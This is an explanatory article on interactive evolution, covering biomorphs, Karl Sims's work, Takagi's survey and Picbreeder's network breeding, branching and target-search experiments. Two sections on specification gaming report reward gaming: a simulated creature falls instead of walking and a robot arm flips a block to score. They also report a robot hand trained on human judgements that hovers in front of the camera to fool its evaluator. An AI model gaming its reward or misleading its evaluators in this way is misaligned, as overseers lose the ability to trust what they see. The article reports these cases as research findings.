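# Interactive evolution: human choice in place of a written objective

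## Breeding by choice instead of by formula

Interactive evolution is a computer search method in which a person chooses which candidates reproduce. The computer displays a set of pictures, sounds or designs, the person picks the ones they like, and the computer makes a new set by copying the picks with small random changes. After enough rounds, the person may have a picture they could not have drawn or described beforehand. Artists and engineers have used the method since the late 1980s. The best documented case is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from 2007 on.

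Interactive evolution belongs to evolutionary computation, a family of search techniques modelled on natural selection. In most of these techniques, a programmer writes a formula that scores each candidate, and the program breeds from the high scorers unattended. Interactive evolution replaces the formula with human choice. A program built to raise a score will often raise it in a way nobody wanted. People who train AI systems face the same problem, and some of them have also turned to human judgement to get around it.

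### The evolutionary loop

Karl Sims, a computer artist at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, used terms from biology to describe how such a program works in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991). Each candidate has a genotype, or genome, which is a coded description, and a phenotype, which is what the program builds from it. In his program for growing plants, the genotype was a list of 21 numbers that governed how fast each segment grew, when it budded and in which direction. The phenotype was the tree on the screen.

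The program begins with a population of genotypes, often random ones, and builds the phenotype of each. Selection, which acts on the phenotype and is not random, then determines which candidates will have offspring and how many. The chosen candidates reproduce with variation, which is usually random and changes the genotype. Their offspring form the next population, and the cycle repeats.

Sims scaled each of a plant's genes to lie between 0 and 1. When the program copied a parent, each gene had a probability of 0.2 of mutating. A mutation added a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4, and the program kept the result between 0 and 1. On average, about four of the 21 genes changed in each offspring. The program could also mate two plants that each had a feature worth keeping, usually by taking each gene from one parent or the other with equal probability.

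The selection step uses a fitness function, a formula that takes a candidate and returns a number, such as the distance a simulated robot covers in ten seconds. Nothing else in the loop depends on what the number measures, so a programmer can replace the formula with a person and leave the rest of the program unchanged. In Sims's system, the person looked at a grid of plants and picked one or two.

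Replacing the formula with human choice does change some things. Sims noted that genetic algorithms, the most common kind of evolutionary program, usually keep populations of 100 to 1,000 or more, whereas he showed people between 20 and 40 candidates at a time. There was also no longer a single best answer, since success depended on opinion and many different results could be worth having. And the computer had to draw candidates quickly enough to hold people's interest. Sims's program for breeding images therefore estimated how long each candidate would take to compute and discarded the slow ones before anyone saw them, so a formula still did a little of the selecting.

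### How a written score goes wrong

Specification gaming means satisfying a stated criterion in a way that defeats its author's purpose. Sims ran into a classic example when he went back to written scores. In 1994 he evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world, and *Evolved Virtual Creatures* describes how he selected them for swimming, walking, jumping and similar feats. On land, the score rewarded speed, and a creature could move fast by falling over instead of walking, so Sims had to rule out falling. His video of the project includes outtakes with other "unexpected methods of cheating".

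Such experiences are common enough that researchers in the field compiled a fact-checked collection of them, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Many involve programs that went against their authors' intentions or exposed bugs that nobody had noticed.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace much of this to criteria that the designer leaves out of a written score. One of their cases comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. A fuller specification would have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, but people seldom think to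 write down that a block should be the right way up. Designers also make assumptions without noticing them, such as that the simulator has no bugs.

Krakovna and colleagues add that a better search algorithm makes the problem worse because it finds the loophole. A weak one may miss it and settle for something close to what the designer meant. On this account the fault lies in the specification, which is a reason to be interested in methods that have no written specification.

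### Biomorphs

Most later work descends from a program that the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote to accompany his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He wanted to show readers how cumulative selection, in which each small change builds on the ones before, can lead to elaborate forms. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he recalls how the program worked. A tree-growing rule drew a branching figure, which he called a biomorph, and nine numbers, called genes, controlled its shape. The parent appeared in the middle of the screen, surrounded by its offspring. Dawkins remembers eight offspring, but a correction gives the number as fourteen. Each differed from the parent by a small increase or decrease in a gene. Clicking on one moved it to the centre, where it produced offspring of its own. Dawkins found that he could get from the first figure to very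 different ones through gradual changes, and that many looked like insects.

The same book contains a program that breeds random strings of letters until they read "Methinks it is like a weasel". There are about 10^40 possible strings, and selection reaches the sentence because Dawkins set it as the target in advance and the program measures every candidate against it. The biomorph program has no preset target. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, a historical essay on Dawkins's use of computers, cautions that natural selection resembles neither program in this respect, since its pressures are not aesthetic and have no preset target.

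Bullock also points out that artists ordinarily make changes and judge whether they are improvements. With biomorphs, the computer alters the current figure at random and the breeder only judges the results. Bullock wonders whether this person is really an artist, and observes that the practice looks much like breeding pigeons or flowers.

A breeder can choose only among the variants the program produces. Dawkins later raised the number of genes from nine to sixteen, adding segmentation (repeated body parts, as in a centipede) and several kinds of symmetry. He says that only then could he breed the kinds of butterflies and flowers he wanted. A later analysis of the biomorph system, *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found that mutation favours simple forms and that this bias can outweigh selection. The analysis concerns natural selection, but a person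 choosing on screen is offered variants with the same bias.

### Sims's images and exhibits

Dawkins had to program segmentation in by hand because a list of nine numbers cannot gain a tenth. Sims wanted genotypes without that limit. For his images, he replaced the list with a formula that takes a point's horizontal and vertical position, x and y, and returns its colour. The formulas could include arithmetic, functions such as sine and cosine, random noise, and image operations such as blurring.

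Mutation rewrote the formula. It might turn the absolute value of x into the cosine of x, or put x inside a new operation, such as x times 0.3. It might also remove an operation or copy one part of the formula into another place. Sims recommended making a mutation that simplified a formula slightly more probable than one that complicated it. Formulas would then grow because someone preferred the pictures that longer ones produced, not because random mutations had accumulated.

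Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations, though at interactive speed that could mean only several minutes. The resulting formulas were five or six lines long, and Sims remarked that users generally stopped trying to work out why a formula produced a particular picture. He wrote that "completely unexpected kinds of images have emerged". He also saw that users could work towards a goal by repeatedly choosing whatever came nearest to it, or could follow whatever looked interesting with no goal in mind.

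Sims then brought the process to the public with an installation at the Centre Georges Pompidou in Paris, described in *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993). A supercomputer displayed 16 pictures on an arc of screens, and visitors stood on sensors in front of the ones they found most interesting. Those pictures survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. Picking one of 16 pictures five times in a row gives 16^5, or just over a million, possible paths, and Sims reported that people with different tastes usually ended up with quite different pictures. The computer also stored pictures that had been chosen repeatedly, so that visitors on later days could continue from them.

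According to *Artificial Creativity* (Fifield, 1994), the Paris installation generated 1.5 million pictures in response to 204,123 choices in a little under two months. Some visitors were shy and others argued, and Sims told Fifield that people were not used to making choices like that in a gallery. Sims's later installation, *Galápagos* (Sims, 1997), extended the idea to animated three-dimensional forms on twelve screens and ran in Tokyo until 2000.

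A system with a human selector turns a judgement into a signal, and the search responds only to the signal. This is easy to overlook when people choose with a mouse, but the floor sensors make it plain. They detected only that somebody was standing in a certain spot. The program treated this as a sign of liking, and presumably it usually was, but a visitor might also stand there because a friend did or because the neighbouring place was taken.

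### Takagi's survey

By the end of the 1990s the method had spread well beyond art. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001), Hideyuki Takagi of the Kyushu Institute of Design in Japan gathered about 250 papers on it, two from the 1980s and 57 from 1999 alone. Graphic art and animation was the most common subject, with 42 papers, followed by industrial design with 29. Others dealt with music, searching image databases, and fitting hearing aids.

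Takagi gave the method two definitions. In the narrow one, evolutionary computation (EC) optimises a system by using a person's subjective evaluation of its outputs as the fitness values. He also described this more briefly as "an EC technique whose fitness function is replaced by a human user". The broad definition covers any evolutionary system with an interactive interface, whoever does the scoring. Takagi used the narrow definition, as did most of the papers he found. The person may rate candidates on a scale or simply choose which ones to keep, and Takagi notes that the simpler method is also called simulated breeding.

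Takagi's most useful distinction is between two ways of including a person's taste in an optimising program. The conventional approach, which he calls analytical, builds a model of how the person evaluates things and puts the model in the program. Takagi thought this hard to do perfectly, particularly for personal preferences. His alternative, which he calls synthetic, puts the actual person in the program as a black-box evaluator, so nobody needs to know how the person arrives at a judgement.

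Hearing aids show the appeal of the second approach. Conventionally, a technician measures some features of a patient's hearing, compares them with normal hearing and adjusts the device accordingly. Takagi (2002), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, the Japanese version of the survey, points out that only wearers can tell how well they hear. An evolutionary program can vary the settings while the wearer listens to speech or music and judges the result. In the tests he cites, listeners preferred this to a conventional way of compensating for hearing loss.

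The gains depend on who is choosing. In another experiment in the survey, people adjusted three lights on a computer-generated figure to create a given impression, either by hand or by breeding. Breeding helped people with little or no design experience but made no significant difference to experienced designers. Takagi's explanation is that experienced designers know what they want and go straight to it, while amateurs proceed by trial and error. He observes that most people can tell good lighting from bad even without the skill to produce it.

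Takagi usually pictures the person as having a target in mind and judging how far each candidate falls from it. The target may shift and the judgements may be inconsistent, but this did little harm to the search in the simulations he cites. The target need not be a precise point, because any two results that the person cannot tell apart count as equally good. The person's patience limits the search, and Takagi put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations. His description fits the hearing aid well, but it fits the gallery visitor less well, because the visitor follows whatever looks interesting and may have no target at all.

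### What is left to game

One claim about interactive evolution is that there is nothing to game when people choose without a formula. A score for speed doesn't distinguish falling from walking, but anybody watching Sims's creature would have seen it topple and bred from another. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people can often recognise success even where they would struggle to define it. And when people breed pictures for their own pleasure, it is hard to see what would count as cheating, since they only want pictures that appeal to them.

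The rival claim is that breeding by choice comes to exploit errors in the person's judgement. Whatever the person chooses leaves offspring, whether or not it has the quality they chose it for. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human judgements to grasp an object, but learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to the evaluator to be holding it. This is not a pure instance of breeding by hand, because the program learned from a reward model trained to predict the human judgements, but the evaluator was still fooled by what they saw. If the claim is right, the danger grows as a thing's appearance becomes a poorer guide to whether it does what the person wants. Somebody who breeds chairs from pictures on a screen, for example, may get chairs that look sturdy but cannot hold a person's weight.

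## How Picbreeder works

Pictures are well suited to breeding by eye because only their appearance matters. Picbreeder let visitors to a public website breed pictures this way and continue from each other's results.

The idea for Picbreeder came from Jimmy Secretan, a graduate student at the University of Central Florida. According to the About page of the revived Picbreeder site, he and four other students spent more than a year building it under Kenneth Stanley, the computer scientist who led their research group. The group had been discussing programs in which one person breeds pictures drawn by small neural networks, the first of which Mattias Fagerlund released in 2003. Earlier evolutionary art was often abstract, but people had used these programs to breed recognisable things such as spaceships and faces. They had no way, though, to share a picture's genome so that a friend could continue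 breeding from it.

Accounts differ on when the site ran. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) write in *Picbreeder* that it opened to the public on 1 August 2007. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt Picbreeder so that AI models could do the choosing, write in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that it launched in 2008 and ended around 2016. The 2007 date is more likely to be right because it comes from the people who built the site. Their first papers about it appeared in 2008, which may explain the later date. After seven years of operation, the site had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users, according to Stanley's slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*. Cameron Henkel, Nicholai Benko and four others revived the site in 2020, according to a page about the new Picbreeder.

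### A breeding session

Visitors could start with a random population or with a picture already on the site. Either way, they saw 15 pictures in a browser window, clicked on between one and 14 that they liked, and pressed a button marked Evolve. The site then showed 15 new pictures bred from their choices, and they repeated this until they had a picture worth keeping.

Earle and colleagues' version follows the original closely and keeps exact copies of the parents on screen among the offspring. A visitor who dislikes all the offspring can therefore choose the same parents again. This would also explain the maximum of 14 parents, since 15 would leave no room for offspring.

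In *Querying Across Time to Interactively Evolve Animations*, Tweraser, Gillespie and Schrum (2018) describe how their recreation of Picbreeder fills the places left after it copies the visitor's chosen pictures. For each place, the program either mutates a copy of one parent, picked at random, or mates two random parents and mutates the result. If a visitor chooses three pictures, their copies take three places and the program breeds 12 offspring from them, regardless of which of the three the visitor liked best.

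Beginners saw only the Evolve button and a Publish button. An advanced mode added a Redo button, which bred a new set of images when none in the current set was worth choosing, and buttons for moving back and forth through the generations. A slider running from "Small Changes" to "Big Changes" set the strength of mutation. Tweraser and colleagues, whose program has a similar slider, explain that a low setting gives fine control, while a high one lets users reach very different pictures in fewer generations.

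A checkbox switched between colour and greyscale. In colour, a menu let the breeder mutate the structure of the picture, its colours, or both. A breeder could get the outline of a fish right in grey and then try colours without changing the outline.

To finish, the breeder selected one picture, pressed Publish and gave it tags such as "Face" or "Bird". The picture appeared on the public site, where others could find it by tag, by rating or in a random selection on the front page. Breeders could also save an unfinished picture privately and return to it later.

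### From network to picture

Picbreeder stores each picture as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network of simple functions that turns a pixel's coordinates into its brightness and colour. The CPPN is the genotype and the picture is the phenotype. The program draws the picture by running the network once for every pixel.

The inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x, its vertical position y, and its distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²). Tweraser and colleagues point out that x and y are enough to identify a pixel, but including d makes it easy to produce radial patterns. The three outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Brightness alone gives the greyscale picture, so Picbreeder can mutate the parts of the network that lead to brightness without changing the colours, or the reverse.

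Each function in the network is a node, and each connection between nodes has a weight. A node multiplies each incoming value by its connection's weight, adds the results, applies its function to the sum and passes the answer on. Secretan and colleagues list five functions: sine, cosine, Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve), sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and identity (which leaves its input unchanged). Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) note in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a single node computing the Gaussian of x is enough to make a pattern symmetrical from left to right, while the sine of x makes it repeat.

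A network with only two functions shows how this works. Let x and y run from −1 to 1 across the picture, with y increasing upwards. The first node is a Gaussian, e^(−u²), where u is its input. It receives x through a connection of weight 2. The second node is a sine, which receives the Gaussian's result through a connection of weight 3. The network therefore computes

sin(3 × e^(−(2x)²)).

The sine node can output a negative number, so the example follows Tweraser and colleagues' program, which ignores any minus sign and treats 0 as black and 1 as white.

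In the middle of the picture, x is 0 and the Gaussian gives 1. Multiplying by 3 gives 3, and the sine of 3 (in radians) is 0.14, which is nearly black. Halfway to the right edge, x is 0.5 and the Gaussian gives 0.37. Multiplying by 3 gives 1.10, whose sine is 0.89, which is nearly white. Halfway to the left edge, x is −0.5, but the Gaussian squares its input, so the brightness is again 0.89. At either edge the brightness is only 0.05. Since y has no effect, the picture consists of two bright vertical stripes on a dark background.

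Now suppose that a mutation adds one connection, from y to the sine node, with a weight of 2. The network then computes

sin(3 × e^(−(2x)²) + 2y).

| Point (x, y) | Brightness before | Brightness after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| (0, −0.5) | 0.14 | 0.91 |

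The two stripes have bent and joined near the bottom into one bright curve shaped like an upside-down bell, with smaller bright patches at the top centre and in the bottom corners. The left half still mirrors the right because the new connection enters after the Gaussian has removed the difference between them. If the mutation had connected x, instead of y, to the sine node, the image would have lost this symmetry.

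One new connection has changed most of the picture, with both sides changing together. Making the same change pixel by pixel would mean altering thousands of points and keeping the two sides matched. Because the network is a formula, the program can also draw the picture at any size without losing sharpness. Kumar and colleagues caution against confusing CPPNs with modern image generators, since each CPPN produces only one picture.

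Secretan and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon McCormack, who writes on evolutionary art, that there are about 10^1,444,944 possible colour pictures of 500 by 400 pixels. Almost all of them look like static, but Picbreeder's functions steer breeding towards patterns with symmetry and repetition, which Secretan and colleagues chose because they are common in nature. They say they intended no aesthetic bias, but recognise that whoever picks the functions influences which patterns appear.

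Secretan and colleagues also evolved pictures by random selection, for a similar number of generations to Picbreeder's own pictures, to see what the networks produce without human choice. The results had more structure than static but did not resemble anything recognisable. Since the networks and mutations were the same, this suggests that the faces and animals on the site came from people's choices. However, Secretan and colleagues present these results as examples, not a measured comparison.

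### Starting small and adding structure

The two-function example grew by one connection, and Picbreeder's networks grow the same way through NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that Stanley developed as a student at the University of Texas at Austin. NEAT starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations. Woolley and Stanley (2011) report in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that Picbreeder's initial networks had five connections and one hidden node (a node between the inputs and the outputs).

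Tweraser and colleagues list three kinds of mutation in NEAT. The first changes the weight of a connection, which in the example might make the stripes wider or narrower. The second adds a connection between two existing nodes, as in the example. The third inserts a new node into an existing connection and gives it a randomly chosen function, so a cosine node might appear between the Gaussian and the sine. Their program can also swap one node's function for another.

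NEAT starts with small networks, so a programmer doesn't have to decide in advance how large a network should be. Nobody knows, for example, how many nodes it takes to draw a face. With too few, evolution couldn't produce one, and with too many, it would have to adjust hundreds of numbers at once from the start. NEAT begins with a few numbers and adds others when the existing ones already produce something worth keeping.

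Sims's formulas could also grow, but Secretan and colleagues distinguish NEAT from programs like his partly by how gradually it adds complexity. They also left out of Picbreeder the ready-made image operations, such as blurs, that Sims included. These operations can produce attractive pictures sooner, but they limit the kinds of pictures a search is likely to reach.

New structure tends to preserve what is already there. Kumar and colleagues explain that if a node produces a symmetrical pattern, a node added after it can produce one too. Secretan and colleagues give the example of a series of faces in which each descendant keeps the earlier features but is more elaborate and more recognisable than the last. Mating is harder when the parents' networks have different shapes, so NEAT attaches a historical marker to each new piece of structure. The program uses these markers to match up the parts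 the two networks share.

By 2010, the average published picture had 50.26 nodes and 146.70 connections. Both numbers rose with the number of generations in a picture's ancestry, with correlations of 0.95 for nodes and 0.97 for connections. None of the three mutations removes nodes or connections, so both numbers would probably have risen whatever people chose. Sims slightly favoured simplifying mutations to prevent this kind of growth.

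### Branching

A newcomer who starts from a random population gets simple patterns, and may well tire, at Takagi's limit of 10 to 20 generations, before anything better appears. Picbreeder addressed this fatigue by letting users branch, which means continuing to evolve a published picture, usually someone else's, while the site keeps the original.

When a visitor chose to branch from a picture, the program loaded a copy of the picture's network and filled the first screen with mutated versions of it. From then on, the session ran as usual. If the visitor published a result, the site recorded which picture it came from and kept both. Any number of people could branch from the same picture and evolve it in different directions. Secretan and colleagues show part of one such family tree, to which 30 users contributed.

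The researchers use two landscapes to show how branching saves generations. One user bred the first from a random start in 40 generations. Branching from it produced the second in 14, because the new picture inherited its shoreline, skyline and general layout. This is one pair that the researchers selected, and turning one landscape into another is presumably easier than turning it into something else.

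The revived site's breeding tips recommend branching from a picture with a long ancestry if you want detail straight away. They also suggest looking at a picture's structure instead of its subject. Binoculars, for example, might make a good starting point for a face because the two circles can become eyes.

Site-wide statistics support the claim that branching lets people build on much longer histories than one person would produce. The sessions that led to published pictures lasted 20.31 generations on average, with a median of 11. Secretan and colleagues also counted all the generations in each picture's ancestry, which they call cumulative generations, and found an average of 151.16 and a median of 135. The site's more than 7,500 published pictures had taken over 155,000 selections. If every breeder had started from scratch and gone through 151 generations, the same number of pictures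 would have taken more than 1.1 million selections.

These figures exclude abandoned sessions, so they cannot show how long a typical visitor kept going. Earle and colleagues later analysed 9,758 published pictures and found a similar pattern, with an average of 21.96 generations per session and a median of 11. About 71% of sessions lasted 20 generations or fewer, and the longest lasted 765.

Secretan and colleagues also found that 88.1% of pictures branched from another picture. This is limited evidence of collaboration, because people could branch from their own pictures as well as other people's. Each active user influenced an average of 2.30 others through branching, but the median was 0, so at least half of active users never published a picture that somebody else developed further.

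### Systems that merge votes

Branching also means that people don't have to agree. Most earlier systems for groups combined everyone's choices into one stream of evolution, as Sims's Paris exhibit did. Other examples in Secretan and colleagues' review include Electric Sheep, a screen saver whose users voted for animations they liked, and Pfeiffer, a website for evolving snowflakes that had received over 68,000 inputs since 2001.

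The Living Image Project is the closest comparison to Picbreeder because it also used NEAT to breed pictures. Its creator announced it in a September 2006 blog post, *The Living Image Project*, which invited visitors to rate images online. Everybody saw the same population and could cast up to 25 votes a day. After about 300 votes, a program used the totals to breed the next generation. According to the site's technical notes, *Living Image Project*, generating and processing a new set of images took about an hour.

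Gathering the votes took much longer. In November 2006, the creator reported in *Update on Living Image project* that each generation was taking two to four weeks. Secretan and colleagues counted 8,346 votes in 14 months for only 25 generations, or roughly 330 votes per generation. On Picbreeder, one person could produce the next generation with a single selection.

Secretan and colleagues also argue that merged votes tend to cancel out. If half the voters favour pictures that are starting to look like faces and half favour spirals, the parents of the next generation will include some of each, and mating can mix the two into something that neither half wanted. Voters have no way to agree on a direction, so a recognisable face or spiral is unlikely to develop. On Picbreeder, the two groups can start from the same picture and breed faces and spirals separately.

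The Living Image Project cannot show how much conflicting tastes mattered, because it was also slow. It ran for only 25 generations, compared with 151 behind an average Picbreeder picture, so even voters who agreed perfectly might not have got far. Its creator thought the images grew more complex and then levelled off by about the eighth generation, but wasn't sure.

Merging votes also brings back a shared fitness measure, which interactive evolution was supposed to remove. The Living Image Project's technical notes describe the votes as a "fitness measure", and every image is scored on the same scale for all voters. The score comes from people instead of a programmer's formula, but an image that a few voters love can still lose to one that many find acceptable. Secretan and colleagues describe a system by Szumlanski, Wu and Hughes that went further. It combined users' judgements into a fitness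 function, which an ordinary evolutionary program then used to breed characters for an interactive story. This spared users a lot of choosing, but it directed all their input towards a single objective.

On Imagebreeder, another site in the review, people could add their creations to a public collection but could not continue evolving anyone else's, so each picture was limited to what one person had the patience to do. Branching lets people build on each other's pictures while keeping control of their own, though it leaves a group with many pictures and no agreed favourite. That suited Picbreeder, whose creators wanted to accumulate any picture that interested at least one person, but it would not suit a group that had to agree on one design to manufacture.

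### Who bred the pictures

By August 2010, Picbreeder had received over 85,000 visits, but just over 500 people had registered. Secretan and colleagues say that most visitors were spectators. Early on, many left too quickly to breed anything. The team added a Quick Start option so that people could begin at once and publish without an account, and anonymous visitors eventually contributed 15.5% of the pictures.

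One user published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the total. Registered users averaged 26.52 pictures, or 17.47 without that person. These averages fit the totals only if fewer than half of the registered users ever published a picture. The researchers also bred 827 of the pictures to get the site started. Picbreeder's collection is therefore largely the work of a small group of enthusiasts, and its results may not show what a random sample of the public would produce.

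Secretan and colleagues consider Picbreeder unusual for how many of its pictures resemble something recognisable, even though its functions do little to favour such pictures. They accept that some earlier systems, including Sims's, made pictures that people may find at least as attractive, and they write that interactive evolution in general is "still no match for true expert practitioners".

They suggest that the networks may need to be orders of magnitude more complex to match the subtlety of traditional art, but their data give little reason to think that complexity alone would be enough. Ratings correlated only weakly with the number of nodes in a picture's network (0.12) and with cumulative generations (0.088). Branching let people start from pictures with long histories and elaborate networks, but a longer history did not reliably make a picture more appealing.

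## Searching without a target and searching for one

Picbreeder's users bred pictures of faces, cars and butterflies from networks that mostly draw blobs and stripes. Stanley and his colleagues think the users succeeded partly because the site as a whole had no objective. An objective is a target fixed before the search starts, against which a program measures every candidate. They argue that a program aiming for one of these pictures from the beginning would usually miss it. If so, choosing by eye can work better than a written score even when nobody games the score.

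### The ancestors of the Skull

Woolley and Stanley's best-known example is a greyscale picture called the Skull, whose ancestry they traced through 74 cumulative generations. The ancestors they show, from generations 12, 20, 36 and 49, resemble things like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and none suggests a skull. From this they infer that the users who picked these pictures liked them for their own sake and weren't trying to breed a skull.

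Kumar and colleagues point out that left-right symmetry appeared in this line between generations 20 and 36, and that a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything skull-like. Because NEAT builds on what a network already does, later pictures inherited the symmetry and then the face. These ancestors were stepping stones, intermediate results that make a later discovery possible, often without resembling it.

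A program could instead have tried to breed the Skull from the start, scoring each picture by its resemblance to the finished image. It might then have scored a symmetrical dish lower than a shapeless blob of the right size, and bred from the blob. Researchers call a score deceptive when raising it leads the search away from the target.

Mazes are a common illustration of how a target can mislead a search. If a program scores a simulated robot by how close it gets to the exit, a robot stuck in a dead end beside the exit scores well, and it has to move away and lose score before it can find the real route. Stanley and his student Joel Lehman instead rewarded robots for doing something new, a method called novelty search. It solved deceptive mazes more often and more quickly than an equivalent search that rewarded progress towards the exit.

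The stepping-stone argument extends this to ambitious targets in general. The more ambitious the target, the less anyone knows about the steps that lead to it, and the less likely a score based on the target is to reward them. Programmers can set a series of easier goals instead, but only if they know the steps in advance. Stanley and Lehman developed the argument in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Woolley and Stanley support it with the example of natural evolution, which produced flight and human intelligence without aiming at either.

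The Skull's ancestry is weak evidence on its own, because a striking picture can have ancestors that don't resemble it even if a search aimed at the picture would have succeeded. Woolley and Stanley therefore ran such a search.

### Six pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley took six pictures from Picbreeder and made each one the target of an automatic search. They used Picbreeder's own network and mutation code, so a failure could not mean that the networks were unable to draw the picture or that NEAT could never find it. The easiest target, Simple, came from a random network in the first generation of a session. The others were the Crescent, the Eye, the Warp (an abstract pattern), the Butterfly and the Skull.

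A program now did the selecting. The population rose from 15 to 150, each run lasted up to 30,000 generations, and each target had 20 runs. The algorithm was very close to Picbreeder's but used speciation, a part of standard NEAT that groups similar networks together to keep the population varied. According to Kumar and colleagues, Picbreeder left this out because human choice already supplied variety.

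The program scored each candidate on a list of features taken from a version of the picture 128 pixels square. The features were the brightness of every pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For a candidate's feature c and the matching feature t in the target, the difference was

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|).

Identical features give a difference of 0. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.1 gives 0.39, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.92, and the largest possible gap gives 0.99. The program averaged d over all the features to get an error, err, and the fitness was

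f = 1 − err².

A perfect copy scores 1, and a run succeeded if it scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley write that this threshold corresponds to an average error of 5.75%. That figure fits a score of 1 − err, but with the squared formula they printed, a candidate could be off by about 13.9% on every feature and still reach 0.75. They also looked at the pictures above the threshold and judged them reasonable matches.

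To check that the score could guide a search at all, they gave the program the correct network structure for Simple and had it find only the five connection weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations. In the main experiment the program also had to find the structure, and it did much worse.

| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations on Picbreeder | Average generations in successful runs | Functions and connections on Picbreeder | Average functions and connections in successful runs |
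|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 6 and 5 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 and 7 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 10 and 16 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | none | 9 and 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | none | 25 and 75 | none |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | none | 23 and 57 | none |

A few very long runs inflate the averages for Simple and the Crescent, whose medians were 965 and 2,320 generations, but the program still needed far longer than Picbreeder's users had. The Warp is perhaps the most surprising failure, because it had taken only five generations on Picbreeder and its network was small. The complexity of the picture alone therefore doesn't explain the difficulty.

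A user who spent 74 generations breeding the Skull would have seen 74 × 15 = 1,110 pictures. Each failed run evaluated 30,000 × 150 = 4.5 million, about 4,000 times as many. But this comparison overstates Picbreeder's efficiency because it counts only the line that led to the Skull and omits all the others people were breeding. By 2010 the site's published pictures had taken over 155,000 selections, which at 15 pictures each means about 2.3 million pictures shown. That is roughly half of one failed run, and it produced more than 7,500 pictures that somebody thought worth publishing. By this count, Picbreeder still looks efficient at finding interesting pictures in general, but not at finding the Skull.

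The successful runs for Simple and the Crescent produced networks with about three times as many functions as the originals. Woolley and Stanley explain the difference by comparing two routes to the Eye. One user bred the original in 12 generations, and for about the first seven the pictures looked nothing like an eye. In the one successful automatic run, the intermediate pictures did look like the target. The score rewarded small local corrections, and each correction added a little more structure to the network. They call the resulting network a "hodgepodge of functions" that draws the right picture inefficiently.

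The networks did not keep growing, as they might have if their extra size came only from longer runs giving NEAT more time to add structure. In the ten Skull runs that Woolley and Stanley show, the best networks after 30,000 generations had between 22 and 29 connections. The original that users had built had 57, so the search seems to have stalled well short of that size.

### Was the target to blame?

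Woolley and Stanley picked their targets from thousands of pictures that Picbreeder's users had already found. Those users only had to find some picture worth keeping, which is much easier than finding one particular picture again, just as being dealt a good hand of cards is more likely than being dealt one specific hand.

Woolley and Stanley accept much of this. They say that breeding the Skull again from scratch would be "virtually impossible" even for a person, which they take as a sign that users had no special talent for reaching targets. They also concede that NEAT has found the Skull only once. They answer that Picbreeder's achievement is its steady supply of interesting pictures rather than any one picture, and that nature has never produced the same organism in two separate lineages either.

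This is a fair defence of Picbreeder, but it narrows what the experiment can show. Aiming at the Skull with this algorithm was a poor way to get it, but nobody has shown that breeding without a target is a better way to get that particular picture. Someone who specifically needs a skull could have trouble with either method.

The score compares pictures position by position, so a good skull drawn slightly to one side would lose points along all its edges. It also levels off for large differences, so a picture that is wrong almost everywhere gains little from a small improvement. A score based on resemblance to skulls in general might have been a better guide.

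Woolley and Stanley reply that no comparison with the finished picture can reward ancestors that don't look like it, and that a more accurate comparison would do more harm because it would penalise them more heavily. The two routes to the Eye fit this reply. But Woolley and Stanley tried only one score, and they assume that the search must pass through pictures unlike the target. Picbreeder's own route did, but another kind of search might take a different route.

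Some Picbreeder users did have goals of their own. Woolley and Stanley say that this doesn't matter much because people who branched from each other's pictures wanted different things, so the site as a whole had no overall goal. They add that users who arrive wanting a flower or a butterfly often find the site frustrating, while newcomers without expectations frequently find something appealing within 10 to 30 generations, often after branching. These observations come from experience with the site, not from a controlled comparison.

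Users probably also formed goals along the way. Once a face had appeared in the Skull's ancestry, somebody may well have kept choosing the offspring that looked most like a face. Kumar and colleagues describe a related habit, "goal switching", in which a user who has been breeding an egg sees a teapot among the offspring and starts breeding teapots instead. This may describe Picbreeder better than a search without goals does, since people could have targets but dropped them easily when something better turned up.

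Replacing the user with a score also added a target and removed human judgment. People tend to find symmetry and regularity beautiful, as Kumar and colleagues note, so breeders may favour networks that are easy to build on whether or not they have a target. Removing the target is not enough by itself, since Secretan and colleagues' random selection had no target either. Woolley and Stanley's experiment did not test people breeding towards the six pictures or a program looking for variety with no target, and both tests would help separate the effects of the two changes.

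### Reaching the pictures by other methods

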